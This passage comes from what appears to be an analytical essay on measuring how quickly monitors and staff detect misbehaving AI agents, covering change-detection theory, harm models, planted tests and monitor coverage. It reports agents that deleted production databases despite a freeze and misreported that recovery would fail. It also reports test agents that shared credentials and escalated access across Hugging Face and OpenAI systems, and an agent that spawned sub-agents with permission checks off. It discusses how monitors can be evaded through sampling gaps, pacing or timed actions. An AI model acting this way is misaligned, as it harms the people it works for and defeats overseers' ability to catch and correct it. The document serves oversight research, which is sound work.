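Page measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and delay by the average time to detection when the change is there from the start. The second measure is too narrow, because a real change can come at any time. But no single procedure has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change while keeping false alarms this rare. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each procedure by its worst case, meaning the expected delay for the least favourable moment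 of change and the least favourable observations before it. For a procedure that averages at least *γ* observations between false alarms, Lorden showed that this worst-case delay can't be much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where *D* is the average amount of evidence in one observation after the change, and that CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

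The formula shows that a monitor can look faster just because it is allowed more false alarms. Suppose each step of a misbehaving agent provides evidence *D* = 0.1. A monitor allowed one false alarm every 1,000 steps needs about 69 steps to detect the agent, while one allowed a false alarm every 10,000 steps needs about 92. The first monitor's mean delay is 25% shorter, although both use the same evidence equally well.

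Lorden's worst case is often considered too pessimistic. Xie and colleagues describe a milder version by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the observations before the change. The milder version makes sense for factory machines, because they don't choose when to fail. But an AI agent trying to avoid detection might time its actions, so the worst case may be the better standard.

A fixed false-alarm rate also needs a stated unit, such as per step or per run. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will flag about 12% of harmless 13-step runs and 87% of harmless 200-step runs. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for predicting during a run whether an agent's final result will be correct, limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole run. For long runs, this is much stricter than applying the same percentage limit to each step.

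A monitor that meets its false-alarm limit on one agent may exceed it on another. Dubey set a CUSUM monitor's threshold using healthy runs of one language model, then applied it to a different model doing matched tasks, where it flagged 75% of healthy runs. The monitor worked well again after recalibration on the new model. A developer would therefore have to remeasure the false-alarm rate each time it changed the model behind its agents.

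The classical results assume independent observations and a change that lasts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed models, notes that the models' outputs depend on what came before and may keep shifting after the change. An agent may also do all its damage in one step, such as deleting a database, which leaves no time for evidence to build up. The Shewhart chart, an older method, tests each observation separately, and Xie and colleagues report that it is the method most likely to raise an alarm at the moment of change.

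In one outside collection of agent runs that Dubey tested, 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, no better than flagging runs at random. For failures this brief, mean delay matters much less than whether the monitor catches them at all.

### Clock time and agent steps

Xie and colleagues note that their 60-observation delay would last two months at one observation a day, or one second at 60 observations a second. The pace can also vary between two uses of the same agent monitor. An agent may act every second or two when it works alone, but only every few minutes when a person has to approve each action.

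Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested what happens to a monitor designed around clock time. The monitor keeps a score of how badly an agent's work is going, which rises with signs of trouble such as errors and fades with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raises an alert on every action for which the score is at or above a threshold. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a debugging agent, changing only the time between actions:

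| Seconds between actions | Runs that ever reached the threshold | Median alerts per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

When the agent takes one action a second, the monitor's score loses less than 1% of its excess between actions, so it builds up and stays high. When the agent takes the same actions at one a minute, the score loses about 24% of its excess between actions and falls faster than new signs of trouble can raise it. A developer who tested this monitor on a fast agent and then slowed the agent by adding human approval could unknowingly stop the monitor from raising alarms.

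A CUSUM that counted steps gave the same alerts at every pace, but it was not necessarily useful, since it raised 26 alerts in the median run and the runs were only 25 to 59 actions long. A version of the clock-based monitor that alerted only when the score first crossed the threshold raised at most three alerts per run at any pace. Its alerts did not match the moments when people thought someone should intervene, but that comparison used a single run, and in Modgil's earlier work three trained annotators had agreed on such moments only slightly more often than chance.

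In five live runs with a small, fast model, Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, the clock-based monitor is almost always on. According to a correction to the paper, more capable models in a production system acted more slowly, and in their shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to reach its maximum. Modgil did not measure any live agent slow enough to silence the monitor completely, so the bottom rows of the table come only from replays.

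A mean latency in minutes is hard to interpret because agents act at different speeds. If staff review an agent's log every 30 minutes, an agent that acts every 1.53 seconds can take nearly 1,200 actions between reviews, while one that waits ten minutes for each approval can take three. A developer that made its agents ten times faster could report the same mean latency as before, even though each agent took ten times as many actions while undetected.

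## How harm depends on undetected time

An agent that acts ten times faster may do ten times the damage in an undetected hour, or it may finish all its damage in the first minute. The cost of a slow detection therefore depends on how harm builds up. Let *T* be the time an incident goes undetected, and let *h*(*t*) be the harm an agent does in an incident that goes undetected for time *t*. The expected harm per incident is the average of *h* over all the values *T* can take:

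$$E[h(T)] = \int_0^\infty h(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *f* is the probability density of *T*. An overseer who knows only the mean latency can work out *h*(*E*[*T*]), the harm from one incident of average length. The two quantities agree for every distribution of latencies only if *h* is a straight line.

### When the mean is the right measure

Suppose an agent copies 100 customer records a minute until someone notices. Then *h*(*t*) = *ct*, with *c* = 100, and

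$$E[h(T)] = c\,E[T]$$

Halving the mean latency halves the expected harm, whatever the distribution of latencies. A fixed cost per incident, such as an investigation, adds a constant to the expected harm.

The classical theory of change detection often starts from the case where each unit of delay adds the same penalty. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes an objective of this kind that Albert Shiryaev studied in the 1960s, which adds the probability of a false alarm to a constant times the expected delay. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) describes the penalty for delay as "frequently nonlinear" in practice.

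Incidents also differ in how fast they do harm. If *C* is the harm per minute in an incident, then

$$E[CT] = E[C]\,E[T] + \text{Cov}(C,T)$$

The last term, the covariance, is zero if the rate of harm is unrelated to the latency, and negative if overseers find the incidents with the highest rates of harm soonest. In the earlier example of ten invented incidents, nine were found after 10 minutes and one after 10 days. If the agents in the nine copied 1,000 records a minute and the agent in the tenth copied one a minute, they took 104,400 records in all. Multiplying the average rate by the average latency, and then by ten, gives about 13 million, roughly 125 times the actual total.

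Mean detection latency is the right measure when harm accumulates at a constant rate within each incident and that rate doesn't vary systematically with latency across incidents. The mean must also include incidents that nobody found. Because an agent can keep doing harm until it is contained, a team that detects quickly but responds slowly should average the time from onset to containment.

### Deadlines and accelerating harm

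Two monitors can have the same mean latency and allow very different amounts of harm. Monitor A finds each of ten incidents after 100 minutes. Monitor B finds nine after 10 minutes and the tenth after 910, which also gives a mean of 100 minutes.

| How harm occurs | Total with monitor A | Total with monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies 100 records a minute | 100,000 records | 100,000 records |
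| The same, but each agent can reach only 30,000 records | 100,000 records | 39,000 records |
| The agent needs 1 hour to break into a second system | 10 break-ins | 1 break-in |
| The agent needs 4 hours to break into a second system | 0 break-ins | 1 break-in |
| The agent starts on one machine and the number doubles every hour | 32 machines | About 37,000 machines |

In the two break-in rows, harm occurs at a threshold *d*, so the expected number of break-ins per incident is *P*(*T* > *d*). The mean can change a lot without changing this probability. If someone had found the ten-day incident in the earlier set after five days, the mean would have dropped from 24 hours to 12, but one incident in ten would still have gone undetected for more than an hour.

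Engineers already use deadlines of this kind for safety-critical equipment. In satellite navigation, standards set a "time to alert", and *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) counts any detection after that time as a miss. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* that where such a deadline exists, the probability of detection within it should replace the average delay. OpenAI's 30-minute targets for alerting staff and pausing work are also deadlines, and they limit harm only if an agent usually needs more than 30 minutes to do serious damage.

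The last row of the table is the case where harm grows faster than time. The engineer Vincent Poor studied a penalty for a delay of *t* steps of the form

$$h(t) = \frac{\beta^{t}-1}{\beta-1}$$

With *β* = 2, delays of one, two and three steps cause 1, 3 and 7 units of harm. With *β* below 1, each further step adds less harm than the one before, as when an agent is running out of records to copy. Halme and Koivunen suggest *β* above 1 for financial losses that compound, and for power grids and communication networks, where one failure can set off others.

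If detection latencies are heavy-tailed and harm grows exponentially with undetected time, expected harm is infinite at any growth rate, because a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. This holds even for the fairly mild lognormal distribution. Real harm stops growing at some point, because there are only so many machines to break into. Expected harm is then finite, but it depends almost entirely on where the growth stops, and a list of latencies contains no information about that.

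The shape of *h* also affects which monitor is best. Liang proves, for a broad class of models, that a larger penalty for delay makes it optimal to raise the alarm earlier, on weaker evidence, if the penalty for a false alarm stays the same. For Poor's penalty, the best procedure is a CUSUM that adds ln *β* to its score at every step, so when *β* is above 1 the score drifts upwards even without new evidence. For a deadline of random length, Tartakovsky and colleagues derive a rule of the same form with a number below 1 in place of *β*, so the score drifts downwards. Two developers whose agents could do different kinds of harm might therefore both be right to choose monitors with different mean delays.

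### Why affected people mostly meet long incidents

Total harm can accelerate even when the incident itself does not get worse. Brooker points out that a company counts each web service outage once, while the number of customers who run into it grows with its length. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

Third Bit's *The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) explains the paradox with buses. Suppose the gaps between buses are 2 minutes or 18 minutes, equally often, so the mean gap is 10 minutes. Long gaps take up 18 of every 20 minutes, so nine in ten passengers arrive during one. Averaged across passengers, the gap they arrive in is 16.4 minutes long. Passengers arrive halfway through a gap on average, so their mean wait is 8.2 minutes, instead of the 5 minutes it would be if buses came every 10 minutes.

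For any durations *X* with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, the mean length of the interval that a random arrival meets is

$$\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{\mu}$$

and the mean time still to wait is half of that.

Brooker's example is a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 minutes, a 99th percentile of 600 minutes and a mean of about 69 minutes. The post gives the mean recovery time that customers experience as around 6 hours, but its printed formula gives about 3. The 6-hour figure matches the first expression above, which for a lognormal equals the mean multiplied by *e*<sup>*σ*²</sup>, here 69 × 5.25, or about 361 minutes. This is the average full length of the outage that a customer encounters when arriving at a random moment. The printed formula halves this, giving the 180 minutes that the customer still has to wait on average. The post's simulation code also records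 the remaining wait, so it matches the 3-hour figure.

Adding up the waiting shows why this matters for harm. If *r* customers arrive each minute, an outage of *t* minutes catches *rt* of them, and they wait *t*/2 minutes each on average, so

$$h(t) = \frac{r\,t^2}{2}$$

If ten customers arrive each minute and none give up, a 30-minute outage causes 75 hours of waiting in total. A 600-minute outage is 20 times as long but causes 30,000 hours of waiting, 400 times as much. In the lognormal example, the longest 10% of outages make up half of all downtime but cause 90% of the waiting. The longest 1% cause 60% of the waiting.

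A leak by an agent could follow the same arithmetic. Suppose an agent posts one customer password a minute on a public site, and outsiders can use each password until the company learns of the leak. The number of exposed passwords grows in proportion to the time before discovery, but their total exposure time grows with the square of that time. Mean latency would then understate the importance of long incidents, even though the agent posts at a constant rate. In the ten invented incidents, more than 99% of the exposed customers would come from the ten-day case.

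### Harm that takes seconds

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on changes was in force. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". It also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, and he recovered the data by hand.

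Here *h* reaches its maximum almost immediately and then stays nearly flat. A monitor that detected the deletion after one minute instead of one hour would not have prevented any of it. At most, Lemkin could have started the recovery sooner, and the agent's false statement about restoring the data may have hindered recovery more than any late alert.

In a second, worse deletion in April 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. OECD's AI incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Most of the harm in such cases comes from repair and lost data, and people usually notice quickly because the service stops working. Adding severe incidents like this one to a developer's records could therefore lower its mean detection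 latency.

Something has to stop the agent before it acts. After Lemkin's case, Replit separated development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr, the software community Lemkin founded, writes that the separation would have prevented the deletion. Better restoration tools would only have reduced the damage. Both measures reduce *h* and leave *T* unchanged.

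A monitor can also help if it reads each proposed command and can hold it back. The monitors in StepShield see steps before they run, but its measures still give credit for alerts that would come too late to stop a deletion. Felicia and colleagues cite the July 2025 case as a reason to measure timing, then compare a detector that alerts at step 4 of 20, "preventing 80% of harmful downstream actions", with one that alerts at the last step. The 80% figure is based on the assumption that harm is spread evenly over the steps. If the agent deletes the database at step 3, an alert at step 4 cannot prevent the deletion, although it would count as early under their three-step rule.

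Checking every action in advance would be slow, but few actions may need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to the newsletter Latent Space, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only irreversible calls needed approval, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls would have to stop about eight times. Recognising those eight beforehand is difficult. A command to delete a database is easy to spot, but a check could miss a web request that happens to contain a password. The 0.8% is also a share of calls, so it doesn't measure how much of the possible harm those calls could cause.

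### Whether long incidents are the severe ones

The case for watching the longest latencies assumes that long incidents do more harm than short ones. For software outages, VOID found no link between an incident's duration and its severity. If the same were true of undetected agents, *h* would be roughly flat, and expected harm would depend on the number of incidents, not on how long they went unnoticed.

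The disclosed agent incidents partly support this objection. Anthropic's fourth incident had the longest latency, at six to eight months, but agents were inactive for nearly all of that time. The Hugging Face incident had a latency of 11 days and involved far more agents.

Unlike an agent that has stopped, one that is still running can keep acting, draw in other agents and gain access to more systems. Engineers can prioritize a known outage over lesser problems, but they can't prioritize an agent that nobody has noticed.

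The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that agents' access widens with time. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the others. By 11 July agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and on 12 July they had administrator-level or similar access to several server clusters. The next day they obtained a key that let them forge administrator credentials for OpenAI's own package store. Agents built on what others had found, so one agent's discovery could increase the harm the others were able to do.

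The number of agents grew as well. According to METR, 53 agents had posted on the main message board three hours after its first message, and 76 had posted after six hours. About 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. Some of this growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, rather than from agents recruiting one another. Many runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

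The agents' activity rose and fell from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed for each day from 9 to 13 July: 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. On 12 July the agents took about half as many actions as the day before, yet they gained deeper access. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of harm, and these five daily counts don't fit a simple doubling curve.

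For Hugging Face, the harm appears to have begun after a delay and then risen quickly. Counting from 8 July, its systems were safe for almost three days, and the agents then did their damage in about two. If OpenAI had detected the activity after seven days instead of 11, it would have prevented little of the break-in. Detection within two days, which OpenAI estimates its current monitoring would have achieved, could have prevented all of it, provided staff had stopped the agents. Harm to OpenAI's own systems followed a different pattern, since agents were still gaining access there on 19 July. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

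The evidence that harm grows while agents go unnoticed comes mainly from one incident, in which agents being tested for hacking ability had reduced safeguards and a way to communicate. The incident shows that harm can grow this way, but not how often it does or how fast it usually grows. The claim that the same happens with agents in ordinary use is an inference from how agents work. This inference is stronger for an agent that holds passwords and can start other agents than for one confined to a single file. To test it, developers would have to record, for each incident, the harm done, how long the agent remained active and how long detection took.

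## Other measures of oversight and how to compute them

Developers can't measure detection latency for incidents that nobody discovers, but they can stage incidents themselves. In a planted test, a tester has an agent do something that looks harmful but isn't, such as opening a decoy password file, then records when it began and whether anyone reacts. Because the tester keeps a list of every staged incident, the ones that nobody notices stay in the count.

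Regulators in other fields already rely on such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the examiner knows. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of action a misaligned agent might take.

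A tester who hands such a transcript straight to a monitor learns only whether the monitor flags it. To measure latency, the tester has to slip the incident into the ordinary flow of agent activity, where the monitor may be reading only a sample or running behind. Suppose a developer plants 20 incidents this way and follows them for 90 days:

| Time until somebody or something flagged it | Incidents | Share of all 20 found by then |
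|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 60% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
| 1 day | 2 | 90% |
| 30 days | 1 | 95% |
| Still unflagged after 90 days | 1 | 95% |

The mean latency of the 19 detected incidents is about 41 hours, but it would be 3 hours without the 30-day case. The median of all 20 incidents is 5 minutes. The 30-day case and the one incident still undetected account for 98% of the total undetected time so far. The mean excludes the undetected incident, which is the longer of the two.

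### Deadlines

The simplest alternative to the mean is the share of incidents found before a deadline *d*:

$$\hat F(d) = \frac{\text{incidents found within } d}{\text{all incidents that began at least } d \text{ ago}}$$

The tester needs only a yes or no for each incident, and an incident that is still open counts as a failure. With a deadline of one hour the share is 80%. For a share *p̂* from *n* tests, a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

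$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

which here runs from 58% to 92%. To get within about 5 percentage points either way, the developer would need roughly 250 tests. That is a lot, but far fewer than the thousands needed to detect a small change in the mean of heavy-tailed latencies.

The result depends heavily on the deadline. A deadline of 59 minutes would give 60% for the same log. A developer that picks the deadline after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its oversight look good, so an overseer should ask for the deadline in advance and ask why it has that length.

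A better-founded deadline is the moment when the harm would occur. Let *T<sub>i</sub>* be the detection latency of test *i*, *R<sub>i</sub>* the time staff then need to stop the agent, and *H<sub>i</sub>* the time from onset to harm. The share of incidents stopped before harm is

$$\frac{\text{number of incidents with } T_i + R_i < H_i}{n}$$

Suppose 8 of the 12 incidents found after 5 minutes imitated a database deletion that takes one minute, and the remaining 12 of the 20 incidents in the log imitated a theft that takes two hours. Even if staff could stop an agent instantly, they would have prevented harm in only 8 of the 20 cases, or 40%. If they needed 90 minutes to stop it, they would have prevented harm in 4 cases, or 20%.

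Ninety minutes is not pessimistic. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. Detection took less than a tenth of the time the agent had. They propose that developers report the sum of these three lags, which they call time-to-review-and-patch.

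StepShield's Early Intervention Rate is also a deadline measure, but it covers only the runs that a monitor flagged. The weak point of any harm-based deadline is *H<sub>i</sub>*. A planted test causes no real harm, so the tester has to guess how long the harm would have taken, and a longer guess raises the score.

### High percentiles

Percentile *p* of *n* latencies, sorted from shortest to longest, is the one in position *pn*, rounded up. The 90th percentile of the log is the 18th latency, one day. The 95th is the 19th, 30 days. The 99th is the 20th, which is known only to exceed 90 days. Open incidents therefore have to stay in the sorted list, at the end.

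The confidence interval needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. If *T*<sub>(*r*)</sub> is the latency in position *r* and *q<sub>p</sub>* the true percentile, then

$$P(T_{(r)} \le q_p) = \sum_{i=r}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

For the 90th percentile and *r* = 16, the probability is 96%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true value is at least an hour. Twenty tests are too few to set an upper limit with the same confidence, because in 12% of samples of that size every latency falls below the true 90th percentile. The developer needs at least 29 tests to set a 95% upper limit on the 90th percentile, 59 for the 95th and 299 for the 99th.

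Large developers have enough observations of ordinary agent activity to estimate high percentiles. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code, a coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed around 45 seconds for months, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so an overseer tracking only the median would have missed that the longest stretches of unattended work had almost doubled.

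These are run times rather than detection latencies, but they matter for detection because a monitor that reads transcripts only after the agent stops can't flag anything before the run ends.

The 99.9th percentile then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic offers several possible reasons, including that the number of users doubled and the new users changed the mix of sessions. A developer could lower a percentile of detection latency in the same way, without improving detection. If it added 20 easy tests to the log, each caught in 5 minutes, the 90th percentile would fall from a day to an hour.

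### The detection curve and the restricted mean

The right-hand column of the log is already a detection curve, *F̂*(*t*), the share of incidents found by each time *t*. When testers have followed some open incidents for less time than others, they can estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. Readers can find the share detected by any deadline, and any percentile, from the curve, so it is the most useful thing a developer could publish about latency.

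The way the curve is plotted can still hide information. On an ordinary 90-day axis, the curve reaches 90% in the first ninetieth of the width, so the difference between 5 minutes and a day disappears. A logarithmic axis makes both short and long latencies visible. A developer could also end the chart at 24 hours, in which case a reader would see the curve climb to 90% but not what happened to the other two incidents.

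For readers who want one number in units of time, the restricted mean cuts every latency off at a limit *τ*, so that an incident found later than that, or never, counts as *τ*:

$$\text{RM}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,\tau) = \int_0^{\tau}\left(1-\hat F(t)\right)dt$$

The sum works if the tester has followed every open incident for at least *τ*, and otherwise the area does. (The earlier comparison of two developers, which counted each missed incident as 30 days, was a restricted mean.) On the log it comes out like this:

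| Limit *τ* | Restricted mean |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 hours |
| 7 days | 19 hours |
| 30 days | 3.1 days |
| 90 days | 6.1 days |

Because no latency is counted as longer than the limit *τ*, the standard error is always finite, even if the latencies follow a power law with an infinite mean. It is 43% of the restricted mean with a one-day limit and 76% with a 90-day limit. A shorter limit makes the estimate less variable, but with a one-day limit, an agent that went unnoticed for months counts the same as one that went unnoticed for a day. A developer free to choose the limit will probably prefer a short one, but it should be based on how long an undetected agent could keep doing new harm.

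### Totals and worst cases

Total undetected time adds up the latencies of all incidents, with open ones counted up to today:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,\ \text{time since onset of } i)$$

For the log, *U* is 122 days and grows by a day every day because one agent is still undetected. A median could stay low in that case. But *U* doesn't distinguish one agent undetected for 122 days from 122 agents undetected for a day each, and with planted tests it depends on how many tests the developer chose to run. An overseer would like to know the total for real incidents. Multiplying the restricted mean by the yearly number of real incidents would give an estimate, but that number is unknown.

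The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face adds 11 days if it counts once, but about 5,600 days if each of the 700 agents counts separately.

The longest open case is the age of the oldest undiscovered incident, here 90 days. It can't be known for real incidents, but it can be measured for unreviewed alerts, because the oldest one in the queue is visible. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate how old that alert could get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes wider monitoring than before, but at the last count the company's staff were reading only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, they would need nearly two years to review them at that pace, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden lengthening of this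 queue as an alarm.

A developer can improve the figure for the longest open case by closing old cases. Staff can mark old alerts as reviewed without reading them, or a tester can retire a planted incident the day before the report goes out. Publishing the duration of the longest closed case alongside that of the longest open one reduces the incentive to do either.

Finally, the average of the worst cases, which financial firms call expected shortfall, covers only the longest fraction *p* of latencies:

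$$\text{ES}_p = E\left[T \mid T > q_{1-p}\right]$$

The worst tenth of the log is two incidents, one of 30 days and one still open after 90, so their average is at least 60 days. Unlike the median, this average emphasizes the long incidents, where most of the harm may be, but it is even less stable than the mean. If we draw 20 incidents at random from the log, with replacement, there is a 12% chance that neither long incident comes up and the average of the worst two is a day or less. There is a 26% chance that the open incident comes up at least twice and the average is at least 90 days.

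More data would help only if the latency distribution did not have a heavy tail. For a power law with exponent *a*, the average of the worst cases equals the latency at the percentile where they start multiplied by *a*/(*a* − 1), which is 3 when *a* = 1.5 and infinite when *a* is 1 or less. With a few dozen incidents, listing the five longest latencies is more honest than averaging them.

### How much the monitors see

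The 20 latencies mean little if the testers planted incidents only where monitors were looking. Suppose instead that the developer's monitors read 80% of its agents' activity, that the testers planted incidents in proportion, 16 in the monitored part and 4 outside it, and that the four outside are the four slow ones. The monitors then caught all 16 incidents in the monitored part within an hour. Of the other four, staff reading logs found two the next day, someone on another team found the third by chance after a month, and nobody has found the fourth.

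Coverage is the number of actions a monitor reads divided by the total number agents take. It would explain this log better than any latency statistic.

A blog post on Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), shows how much coverage can vary within one company. One of its monitors read all the extended-thinking outputs of common agent set-ups. Another read 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. If a monitor reads a random fraction *s* of calls, and *k* calls in an incident would each give the agent away, the chance of reading at least one is

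$$1-(1-s)^k$$

When the monitor reviews 0.2% of calls, an incident with one revealing call has a 1 in 500 chance of having that call reviewed. The chance that at least one is reviewed rises to 18% with 100 revealing calls and reaches 50% at about 350. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

The same post describes an incident outside the covered part. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

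A company can easily inflate its coverage figure by leaving deployments out of the denominator. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's claim of near-complete coverage applies to its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI's to "most" deployment settings. Coverage also depends on who does the reviewing, so the same company could truthfully report nearly 100% for its AI monitors and nearly zero for its staff. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff review at most 0.0001% of its agents' transcripts, and that OpenAI escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions to people. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise describes a typical lab where tens of cases a week reach human reviewers.

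### Recall on planted tests

The monitors flagged 16 of the 20 planted incidents, a recall of 80%. A developer that planted tests only where its monitors were running would get 100%.

An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop the agent. Suppose they stopped it after 12 of the 16 alerts and dismissed the other four as false alarms. Those four incidents still count as detected in the log, even though oversight failed. GovAI asks developers to report each stage separately, including the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time lag. Pistillo and colleagues prefer a single miss rate, the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. In the log, the monitor and its reviewers together failed to stop 40% of incidents. The single rate is harder to game, but the separate measures show which stage needs fixing.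 A developer with the data for either approach can report both.

Outsiders currently get neither. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard those flags before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this would be unimpressive if employees notice only obvious cases.

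Planted tests can reveal failures that no list of alerts would. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a monitoring method on 120 synthetic bundles of audit documents, 100 with one inserted error each and 20 with none. The inserted errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean baselines, which nobody could have shown without knowing where the errors were.

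Planted tests can also make a monitor look better than it is. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping tamper-evident records of agent runs, found and removed all 14 passwords and keys that its developers had planted. But the developers say they shaped the 14 to match the scanner's own rules, so the perfect score doesn't show how many real credentials the rules would miss. Reviewers also look harder when they suspect a test, and an AI monitor may too, so Pistillo and colleagues think planted tests plausibly overstate detection in real use. For a fair test, someone other than the monitor's builders should design the incidents, and nobody on duty should know when they will come.

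### False alarms, finders and follow-up

If the monitors in the example flag 20 of 1,000 harmless runs, their false-positive rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. Small samples give much less precise estimates. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, reports no false alarms in nine harmless episodes. A detector that flagged 28% of such episodes would still raise no false alarms in nine of them about one time in twenty.

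The choice of harmless runs can affect the measured false alarm rate more than the number of runs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that plant false memories in an agent. An earlier version had measured false alarms on sessions that attackers had tampered with but that leaked nothing. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged 24.7% when memory lookup was optional for the agent and 57.6% when it was mandatory. It flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending a message, so a developer could have reported almost any false alarm rate by choosing the task.

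Who found each incident is the easiest of these measures to record. In the log, monitors found 16 incidents, people found 3 and nobody found 1. The O'Reilly chapter reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure noticed that detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did. They began tracking the share of outages that monitoring caught, and regard a high share as necessary but not sufficient for quick detection. The share doesn't show incidents that nobody found. It can also rise because outsiders have stopped reporting, and a team can rig it by crediting the monitor for an alert that the team read only after a complaint.

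The share of alerts that led to action also needs interpretation. Staff in the example acted on 12 of the 16 alerts about planted incidents and 2 of the 20 about harmless runs, for a total of 14 of 36, or 39%. From that percentage alone, a manager couldn't tell whether the monitor was noisy or the staff careless. Planted tests help distinguish the two because the tester knows which alerts were real.

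Reviewers do sometimes dismiss alerts carelessly. Anthropic admits that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags from its automated monitors as false positives. These flags concerned faulty training environments, not misbehaving agents, and the dismissals kept those environments in use longer. The rate also counts any action, whether or not it was the right one, so a team that opens a ticket for every alert has a rate of 100%.

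*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes embedding outside assessors in a company to go through past flags, check how staff handled them, and judge whether staff reviewed them soon enough to prevent harm. This assessment is hard to fake, but it produces a judgment rather than a statistic.

### The case for reading incidents closely

Nash calls the duration of software outages "grey data" and gives the example of the video company Wistia. Its average for one quarter looked terrible because updating some logs had taken 116 hours, but the staff weren't especially worried. John Allspaw, writing for Adaptive Capacity Labs, argues that means and medians of incident durations obscure more than they reveal. Two 54-minute incidents can have almost nothing in common. Allspaw would rather know which data sources engineers distrust, how they decide to call for help, and whether they believe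 they have the authority to shut something down.

OpenAI's responders understood the alert of 27 June and still let the test continue. Any latency statistic would count this as a detection, but explaining the decision would require an account of what the responders knew and what they thought they were allowed to do.

Nash recommends four things in place of duration statistics:

- Service-level objectives, which are targets for how well a service works for its users, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding in a month.
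- The cost of coordination, an idea from Laura Maguire's doctoral research. It covers how many people and teams an incident drew in, how many tools and chat channels they used, and whether anyone had to get up at night.
- Participation, such as how many people read incident reports or come to review meetings by choice.
- Near misses, where something almost went wrong.

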